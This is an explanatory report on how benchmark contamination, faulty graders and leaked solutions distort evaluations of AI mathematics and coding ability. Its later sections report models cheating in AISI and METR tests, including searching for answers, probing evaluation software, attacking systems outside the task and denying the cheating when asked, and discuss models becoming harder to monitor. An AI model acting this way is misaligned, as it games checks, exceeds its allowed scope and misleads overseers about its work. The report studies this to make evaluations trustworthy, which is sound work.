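The problem from discrete geometry shows why an unpublished answer can still overlap heavily with published work. Richard Schwartz had recently proved that a smooth paper Möbius band, a strip whose ends are joined after a half twist, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he set a version for surfaces made of flat triangles that stretch and shrink, so that nobody could just quote his theorem. He wrote beforehand that someone without his earlier solution might work on the problem for years, and that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

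Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's published proof. Two of them reused his labels for the parts of the figure without crediting him for the argument. The systems may have memorized the paper in training or found it during the test, when the organizers allowed some access to papers online. Schwartz's paper was close to what this report calls a semantic duplicate. Translating the proof into the new setting still took skill, but a pass on this problem gives little reason to think the systems could have found the central idea themselves.

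One system solved a problem about random heat flow with a new approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. On a problem about weighted sums of coin tosses, ProofCouncil proved a family of cases that appeared to be new, but it missed the link to a known conjecture that the human solution relied on. No system made substantial progress on a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes.

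Human grading is also somewhat uncertain, so passing expert review is less conclusive than it sounds. To build a test for proof checkers, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) excluded one error-prone system and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed. This left 16 of the roughly thirty solutions from the other systems, 13 flawed and 3 correct. Some of the disagreements may have been about how serious a flaw was, not whether there was one.

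### The third batch

The third batch followed in October 2026, with ten new problems and five systems. Referees now scored correctness separately from exposition and attribution, and wrong answers could earn negative scores. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts a problem as passed if its average correctness score was at least 0.5, which allows for small, easily fixed errors. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models that each system used.

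| System | Main models | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| Single query to OpenAI's model | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reports that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. The single queries to GPT-6 Astra cost only $36 in total. MerLean ran the same model in a harness and solved fewer problems than the single queries did, so a harness can also make results worse. Siege submitted nothing on some problems, which was reasonable under negative scoring but makes its total hard to compare with those of the other systems.

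These scores are strong evidence that the best systems can prove research-level statements without a stored copy of the proof. They are weaker evidence of how fast systems improved between June and October. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed. First Proof says ProofCouncil improved by two problems, but the team's own count of six in June would make the improvement three. Referees also found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, which makes it harder to see how much a proof borrows from earlier work.

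Each batch is fresh only until the organizers publish the solutions along with the results. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten problems of the second batch, one of them with a partial answer. Its developers switched off web search, which blocks one way for answers to leak. But the human solutions had been public since June, so evaluators would also need to know the underlying models' training cutoffs before giving this score the same weight as the original ones.

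### The same problems with and without the web

Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, measured how much access to a published solution helps. They collected 110 mathematical problems that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. They gave 40 of these to seven AI agents under three conditions: no search, search limited to material that was public before 6 January 2026, and access to the live web. Every solution had to be a formal proof in Lean, a program that checks each step.

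Each attempt could last up to three hours. In the runs reported below, the researchers kept resuming the agent until it succeeded, ran out of time or stalled.

| Agent | No search | Search limited to before 6 January | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 |
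| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Across these runs and a second set in which agents could stop whenever they liked, agents with the live web succeeded 181 times. In 167 of those successes, the agent had fetched a page containing the solution. For one Erdős problem, none of the 28 attempts without the live web succeeded, but 11 of the 14 with it did, each after the agent opened the problem's page or its discussion thread. GPT-6.1-sol had seven successes without search and 27 with the web. If the seven were all among the 27, it could have achieved only about a quarter of the 27 unaided.

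Limiting the search to older material did not consistently help the agents. They gained from access to the solutions rather than to the literature in general. In the two conditions without live web access, 44 of the 53 successes were on the three easiest problems, which have short human solutions.

A date after the training cutoff did not guarantee that these problems were fresh. For 55 of the 110 problems, the published solution credits an AI system, most often one of OpenAI's, with the key mathematics. A later model from the same developer may have inherited something from the system that found the proof. Yao and colleagues therefore also report results that exclude such problems and any solved by the model's cutoff date. Without search, GPT-6.1-sol solved 4 of the remaining 15, which is close to its overall rate, but the sample is very small.

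Failures on fresh problems can also mislead. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 could decide when to stop, it solved none of the 40 problems without search and typically gave up within minutes. It solved four once the researchers resumed its sessions. An evaluator who based expectations on the shorter runs would have underestimated it.

### Open problems and machine-checked proofs

When nobody has solved a problem, a model can't copy a complete solution from its training data or the internet, but the evaluators also have no answer to check against. Some benchmarks avoid this difficulty by using problems whose solution is an object that a computer can test, such as a graph with certain properties, but most open problems require a general proof.

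*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Lean to check such proofs. The research organization Epoch AI released the benchmark in September 2026. It contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized. Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, chose the 68 from 652 that were still open. He looked for problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, because many of the Erdős problems that AI systems had solved earlier were obscure and required only small changes to known methods.

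A model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation. It works without network access and has a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It can look up known results in an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

A separate program called Comparator then checks the proof against a trusted statement of the conjecture. Only the text of the proof leaves the model's environment, so a model gains nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean. Comparator requires the submitted theorem and every definition it depends on to be identical to the trusted versions, so a model can't prove something that merely resembles the conjecture or redefine a term to make it trivial. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out assuming the result. Comparator also replays the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the small core of Lean that verifies each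 step.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture in this run, but doing so cost $405. The evaluators had tracked its spending using an older model's lower prices, and they excluded this result when they learned the correct prices.

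Two successes in 68 attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, at 95% confidence. In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the conjectures at least once.

| Erdős problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
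| 74 | Networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Primes that divide sums of pairs from a set | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Possible growth rates for networks that avoid a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts on problems 74 and 126, while the other four models each tried both problems once and failed. That difference is much harder to attribute to luck than the headline score of two against zero. But none of the evaluators' 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other conjectures succeeded. The five-problem total cost over $220,000 in computation and counts the best of several tries, so it is not comparable with the score of 2 out of 68.

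The repeated solutions also test Song's idea that a model repeats answers it remembers and varies those it works out. Bloom's first impression was that the four proofs of problem 126 contained three distinct arguments, as did the six disproofs of problem 74. That variety fits the view that the model worked them out. But the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same, even though there was no known disproof to memorize. A repeated solution alone is therefore weak evidence of a leak.

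A low score on this benchmark can understate mathematical ability. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, particularly if Lean's library lacks standard results that the argument needs. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply another famous open problem, which mathematicians would often regard as a major advance.

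Later results went well beyond five problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released work on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its internal model had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all those attempted, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. In November, work with Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. These successes make it hard to defend a low prior that the newest systems have research-level ability, but they don't provide a success rate for any particular kind of problem.

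### What an open problem leaves possible

"Open" often means only that the person keeping a list of problems knows of no solution. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems. Liu recounts that one of these problems, number 397, had been a question on the Chinese team selection test for the 2012 Olympiad. Yao and colleagues also removed a problem from their collection after a second review found the answer in the literature. Overlooked solutions are more likely for obscure problems than for famous ones that many specialists have studied, which is another reason to prefer a selection like Bloom's.

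A famous problem can still have a short solution that everyone missed. The Erdős–Sós conjecture (problem 548), which dates from 1962, holds that a network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links must contain every possible tree with k points. GPT-6 Astra's proof counts the links from the first point to later ones, added up over every ordering of the n points. For a network with m links, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. The proof then shows that if some tree with k points is missing, this total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, which contradicts the assumption. Decades of failed attempts are good evidence that a problem is hard for people, but not that its solution must be long or complicated.

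The formal statement may also be wrong. Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement it was given, so people have to check that this statement expresses the original problem. A missing condition can turn a deep conjecture into an easy exercise. When a model "solves" one of their 90 open problems, Yao and colleagues consider an error in the statement the more likely explanation, so they review the statement before making any claim.

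Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of really solving an open problem, 2% of the formal statements contain an error that makes them easy, and the model would exploit such an error half the time. The chance of a false success is then 1%, so only about a third of accepted proofs would be real solutions. If careful review reduced the share of faulty statements to 0.2%, about 83% of accepted proofs would be real solutions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that the team had generated automatically. The other 50 came from a public library of formal conjectures, and he chose among the versions when several were available.

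The distinction has mattered in practice. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an agent attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. The nine statements covered seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously solved only four of them. In one case, the outcome depended on what "density" meant. The agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third. A dispute over the formal statement also followed OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion.

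Even when a problem is open and its statement is sound, the model may have assembled the proof from known steps. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom cite, treats this as a matter of degree. At one extreme, the model reproduces a complete solution from the literature. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can count as legitimate research. The examples in this section fall at different points in this range.

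| Overlap with earlier work | Example | What a pass is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| A complete solution exists | Erdős problem 397, which matched a contest question | Recall, or skill at contest problems |
| A published proof carries over to a new setting | First Proof's Möbius band problem | Finding a relevant proof and adapting it |
| A known technique solves a new problem | First Proof's computability problem, where referees recognized an earlier mathematician's method | Choosing a technique and applying it |
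| The solution differs from the known human one | First Proof's problem about random heat flow | Devising an argument, unless it has an unnoticed source |
| Nobody had a solution | Erdős problem 126 | Finding new mathematics, with an uncertain share of new ideas |

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that mathematicians may need considerable time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of existing work. Some of the overlap may not appear in print. Liu reports that after OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas came from their own unpublished work.

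How much the overlap matters depends on what the evaluators want to claim, as with the factory-scheduling thread in the railway example. Before they credit a model with inventing a method, they should ask a specialist what was new in its solution.

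## Audits of graders and of what models did during the test

Fresh problems make it less likely that the model saw the answers in training, but the grader can still be wrong, and the model may still find an answer during the test. After a surprising pass, evaluators can recheck the verdict with stricter tests or human reviewers, and read the transcript of what the model wrote and did to see whether it found an answer.

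### Correct answers that graders reject

In SWE-bench Verified, the model gets a bug report or change request from an open-source software project and has to write a patch, meaning a change to the code. The tests used to grade it come from the project's developers, who wrote them to check their own patch. Engineers reviewed the tasks before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, but they missed many faults.

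OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI chose these because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

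In 49 of these tasks (35.5% of the sample), the tests were too narrow because they required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are labels that say what kind of data a variable holds. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the developers chose. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check any of its work.

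In another 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. One of these tasks came from a patch that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The task described only one, but the tests checked all three. The other seven tasks had various faults.

These 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other tasks but none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so models had little room left for real improvement.

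An overly strict test also makes a pass more suspicious, because an able model will probably fail it, while a model exposed to the developers' patch can supply the required name. In the original railway example, an able model passed 80% of the time, and a pass meant a 22% probability that the model was able. If overly strict tests cut the able model's pass rate to 10%, that probability would fall to about 4%. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to pass such tasks if the tasks had appeared in their training data.

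OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final judgement, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI didn't publish the verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't check whether a surprising pass was on a broken one.

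Answer keys can be just as unreliable. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that experts wrote and checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a second version in June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

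| FrontierMath | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Errors were about as common in the hardest problems as in the others, but Epoch AI had to remove 14% of the hardest problems and under 2% of the others.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposted Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed broadly similar. That makes sense if all the strong models had lost points on the same problems because of wrong answer keys. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4. If the errors in the old Tier 4 had made all 19 faulty problems unanswerable, the highest possible score on it would have been 62%. An evaluator who relied on the old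 version could therefore have been surprised by the new scores even though the models had not changed.

### Wrong answers that graders accept

Researchers look for the opposite error by running stronger tests on work that has already passed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11,041 patches that 30 leading coding agents had submitted to SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the original tests.

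The researchers used GPT-5 to write additional tests, first for code that the patch affected but the original tests never reached. GPT-5 then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed all the existing tests, and new tests to catch them.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or about 20%. The top agent dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, a program had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed.

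Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where the new tests were too strict because they required details of the developers' own patch. They revised or removed those tests before calculating the figures above. With all 53 tasks excluded, the tests still rejected 1,683 patches, or 15% of the original total. Two of the researchers examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 of the rejections to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Because they set out to classify errors, this was a weaker check than asking independent reviewers whether each patch was acceptable.

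The share of wrong passes that researchers find depends on how thoroughly they check. Tests from an earlier project called UTBoost rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. An evaluator who ran only those tests might have concluded that almost every pass was correct.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared each model's patch with the developers' patch by running both on the same inputs. The counts below come from a review of such studies, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Of 877 patches that had passed the benchmark, 68 (7.8%) failed when the researchers ran all of the developers' tests instead of the benchmark's selection. The comparison flagged 260 patches as suspicious, most of which had passed all the developers' tests.

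A patch can differ from the developers' patch and still be correct. When the researchers examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand, they judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, often because the bug report was too vague to establish what the program should have done. The share of incorrect patches could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 95%.

Wu and colleagues also describe simpler faults in the software that runs the tests. UTBoost found that the script that reads the test results had misread some of them, and correcting it changed the verdicts on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified. In one older benchmark, the model had to repair the same program that then ran the tests, so a bad repair could affect its own grade.

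False passes also become more common when a model can revise its work until it passes. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote patches and could check them against tests that another AI system generated. At first, 229 patches passed these visible tests, but 50 of those failed the hidden tests. After rounds of revision, 251 passed the visible tests and 64 of those failed the hidden ones. Revision added a net 8 patches that passed both sets of tests and 14 that passed only the visible ones.

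Hard benchmarks don't necessarily have stricter tests. When Yu and colleagues repeated their experiment on 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit of Pro also found tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. In Rao and colleagues' check of mathematics answers, people also found more faults than the AI did.

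### Auditing passes as well as failures

OpenAI chose its 138 tasks because o3 often failed them. That is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it would miss a test that accepts anything, because o3 would have passed it every time. Wu and colleagues warn that, for a similar reason, the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, retested only patches that had passed, so they could not find correct patches that the original tests had rejected.

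Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at hard tasks and gets 100 right, so its true score is 10%. The grader wrongly rejects 20 of those and wrongly accepts 45 of the 900 incorrect attempts, which gives the model 125 passes and a score of 12.5%. An auditor who reviews only the failures will find the 20 wrong rejections and raise the score to 14.5%. An auditor who reviews only the passes will find that 36% of them are wrong and lower the score to 8%. Getting to 10% requires reviewing both the passes and the failures.

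For a single surprising pass, the second kind of audit matters more, because the evaluators already know which verdict they doubt. Rao and colleagues' formula for the share of false passes assumed that the grader accepts every right answer. If it rejects a share r of them, the formula becomes

share of passes that are false = (1 − a)e / [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)e],

where a is again the model's true success rate and e the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts.

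| True success rate | Grader accepts 1% of wrong answers | It also rejects 30% of right answers | Grader accepts 0.1% of wrong answers and every right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 11% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 59% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 74% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 93% | 50% |

A grader that accepts 1% of wrong answers produces more false passes than genuine ones when the true success rate is below about 1%. At a success rate of 0.1%, there are ten false passes for every genuine one. If the grader also rejects some correct answers, the ratio gets worse because there are fewer genuine passes.

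Older program-repair tools show how often incorrect patches can pass tests. These tools try huge numbers of small code changes and keep any that pass. Wu and colleagues cite a collection of 1,988 passing patches from one such tool, PraPR. Earlier researchers had labelled only 83 of them as correct, so about 96% of the passes were false.

The results for SWE-bench Verified allow a rough estimate of e. On the stricter tests, the top agent solved 62.2% of the tasks and failed 37.8%. The original tests had passed 16.6 percentage points of those failures, or about 44% of its wrong patches. This assumes that all the new rejections were correct. If a model really solves a task 2% of the time and the tests are that lenient, about 96% of its passes would be false. The estimate is probably too pessimistic for very hard tasks, because a wrong patch for an ordinary bug is often nearly right, while a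 failed attempt at a two-week project may not come close to working.

Evaluators can measure e directly by giving the grader work that they know is wrong. For the railway task, they could start by submitting an empty file, the original slow program and a program that cancels every train. To show with 95% confidence that the grader accepts fewer than 1% of wrong programs, they would need it to reject about 300 varied wrong programs without accepting any. These programs should contain the kinds of mistakes a strong model would make, because a grader that rejects empty files could still accept those mistakes.

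AI-written tests aren't yet a reliable substitute for this work. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that checks generated tests against patches the original benchmarks had already graded. The best system wrote tests that the faulty program failed and the developers' fix passed on 59% of the tasks. Its tests also accepted every sampled patch with a passing grade and rejected every one with a failing grade on only 9% of the tasks.

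Human reviewers don't always agree either. In another study in the review, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Five of them judged each patch independently, and all five agreed on only 118 patches. When a pass is surprising, it helps to ask reviewers for a specific input on which the program fails, because anyone can then check it.

### What models did to get the answer

Transcripts can show whether a model looked up a solution or exploited the test instead of doing the task. The grader's verdict, even when correct, doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

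The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. The term doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI used a second AI model to search the transcripts for such actions, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported how often AISI found them.

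| Model | Runs in which AISI detected attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the task, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 67 of 475 runs, so its margin of error is about three percentage points, and the smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

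These rates are probably too low, because the monitor misses some attempts. They also include failed attempts, so they don't show how much cheating raised the scores. AISI's staff also review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and say that to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has affected those results.

As with grader errors, even a low rate of successful cheating can explain most passes on a hard task. The rate may rise when a model can't make progress. AISI once made a task impossible to solve by mistake. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems, which set off a security alert.

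The repository history in the railway example is a real problem for coding benchmarks. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how Epoch AI tries to prevent this in its own tests by deleting all project history from after the bug report and blocking internet access. This is safer than relying on someone to notice the copying afterwards.

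### How cheating changed one measurement

The evaluation organization METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some cases, the model's submissions exposed information about the hidden tests. In another case, the model found hidden code that contained the expected answer.

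The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure |

An evaluator who read only the final grades would have reported a time horizon at least 24 times as long as METR's usual method gives. The difference was so large because a few long tasks largely determine the estimate. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several of those tasks.

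METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model that might have solved the task without the shortcut. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, with three honest successes, two honest failures and five runs in which it cheats successfully. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluators discard those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. If the model cheats only when it is stuck, 30% is the best estimate of its honest ability. If it takes any shortcut it notices, even on tasks it could do, 60% is closer. The evaluators can find out which applies by removing the shortcut and running the test again.

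METR instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That is a reasonable use of a prior, but the trend would also count against a model that really had made a large jump.

METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated slightly less often than the older GPT-5.4. A cheating rate from one set of tests is therefore only a rough guide to the rate in another.

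### What a clean transcript can establish

If reviewers find no sign of cheating in a transcript, how much that proves depends on the kind of leak. A model can't search the web or open a file without taking an action, so a complete record of its actions can almost rule out those routes. The record should come from the test environment. Reviewers also need to know what a leaked answer would look like, or they might see the model open an ordinary-looking document and not realize that it contains the solution.

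The model's own account is much less reliable. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, the models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action that AISI classified as cheating. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

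Memorized answers are even harder to detect, because recalling one requires no visible action. Reviewers have sometimes treated a correct answer without any working as a sign of memory, as with the patches that Song's test model produced within six seconds. This sign has become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

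One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

Suppose a model that remembers an answer gives it without showing any work 80% of the time. If a model that had to solve the problem would omit the work only 5% of the time, the missing work multiplies the odds of memorization by 16. If it would omit the work 40% of the time, the missing work only doubles them. This change matters most for short problems. The railway rewrite would take a specialist two weeks, so it would still be very suspicious if a model produced it at once without examining the code.

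A model can write a plausible derivation that leads to an answer it already knows, so careful reasoning in a transcript doesn't prove ability either. A transcript is stronger evidence if it shows the model trying approaches that fail, measuring the results and changing its plan in response. Reviewers can check those steps against the record of the programs the model ran.

To see how much evidence a clean transcript provides, suppose that the 5% chance of a leak in the original railway example is made up of 3% for a leak in training and 2% for one during the test. The evaluators read the transcript, a check that would catch nine in ten leaks during the test, and find nothing. They then run stricter tests on the program that would catch nine in ten grader errors, and again find nothing.

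| Checks completed, with nothing found | Probability of ability | Probability of ability if the task is too new to have leaked in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 36% |
| Transcript | 29% | 58% |
| Transcript and grader | 35% | 85% |

After both checks, real ability is by far the most likely explanation for the model's success on the new task. It is still less likely than not on the older task, because neither check can detect a memorized answer.

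## Surprising results traced to leakage, and results that stood

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company had judged almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the best published score had gained in the previous six months. OpenAI treated the result as a sign of contamination in its own model.

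### A parameter that the task never named

OpenAI's example comes from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. GPT-5.2 had to add a feature to an older copy of the code, and the hidden tests used that feature through a parameter called `edit_only`. The task description didn't mention that name, so the tests were too narrow in the same way as those that required `get_annotation`. GPT-5.2's written reasoning refers to an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did introduce the parameter in version 4.1. OpenAI concluded that the model had information from Django's release notes.

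Passing an unfair task like this is much stronger evidence of exposure than passing a fair one, because a model that hasn't seen the fix is unlikely to guess the required name. Suppose such a model would guess it 2% of the time, and a model that had seen the fix would supply it half the time. A pass then multiplies the odds of exposure by 25, which raises a 30% prior to about 91%. Now suppose an able model passes a fair task 80% of the time without exposure and 90% of the time with it. A pass on that task raises the same prior only to about 33%.

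The argument depends on how easy the name is to guess. An engineer who knows Django's naming habits might find `edit_only` fairly natural. If a model that hadn't seen the name would guess it 20% of the time, the pass raises the probability of exposure only to about 52%. The remark about version numbers in the model's reasoning therefore matters, because a model that had only guessed the name wouldn't also give a release date.

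Exposure also doesn't show that GPT-5.2 couldn't program. Release notes are ordinary documentation that working Django developers read. The model still had to write the feature, and it may have needed to recall only the name.

### What three developers' models could recite

OpenAI then looked for exposure in the chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It gave GPT-5 the identifier, description, official fix and tests of each task, and allowed it 15 turns to draw those details out of the model being tested. One judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given too much away, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

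For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description. Some of the published examples are more convincing than others.

The best example came from Gemini 3 Flash. The prompt contained only the task's identifier, which is the project's name and a number. The model described the bug, which let usernames end with a line break, and wrote out the corrected text pattern with the exact line numbers of both changes. It could hardly have done that without having seen the fix.

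GPT-5.2 received a task's identifier and part of its description, including the statement that some code "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It named the right class and method and gave the exact condition that the developers had added. OpenAI calls this the exact official fix, but the model put the new lines too early, before the code that looks for the username under another name. This could lock out users on a site where people log in with an email address. That excerpt described most of the problem, so a good programmer might have guessed much of the answer from it.

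Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from Astropy, a software library for astronomers, and the four lines of code below it. The official fix deletes those lines, so they were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and any model taking the test can read them in its copy of the project. The prompt had also described what the fix did. The quotation is good evidence that Claude had trained on Astropy's code, but much weaker evidence that it had seen the solution.

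These examples are the best of up to 1,500 conversations, and GPT-5 had the answers it was looking for. They show exposure on particular tasks, but not how common it was or how many points it added to any model's score. OpenAI still stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, which seems right to me because the 31 passes and the Gemini example are enough to make small gains on the benchmark impossible to interpret.

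### Solutions that were already in print

A few months earlier, OpenAI had made a similar mistake. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, its vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on eleven others, all of which he said had been open for decades. The claim was surprising because no language model was known to have solved even one such problem by itself.

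Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Weil deleted the post. His colleague Mark Sellke had described the problems more carefully, as "listed as open".

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". That seems too harsh on the model, since the misleading claim was Weil's. In November 2025, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, including Weil and Sellke, classified the first part of their work on Erdős problems as "deep literature search" in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. Finding a paper that the keeper of the list had missed is useful, but it is a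 different ability from proving a theorem.

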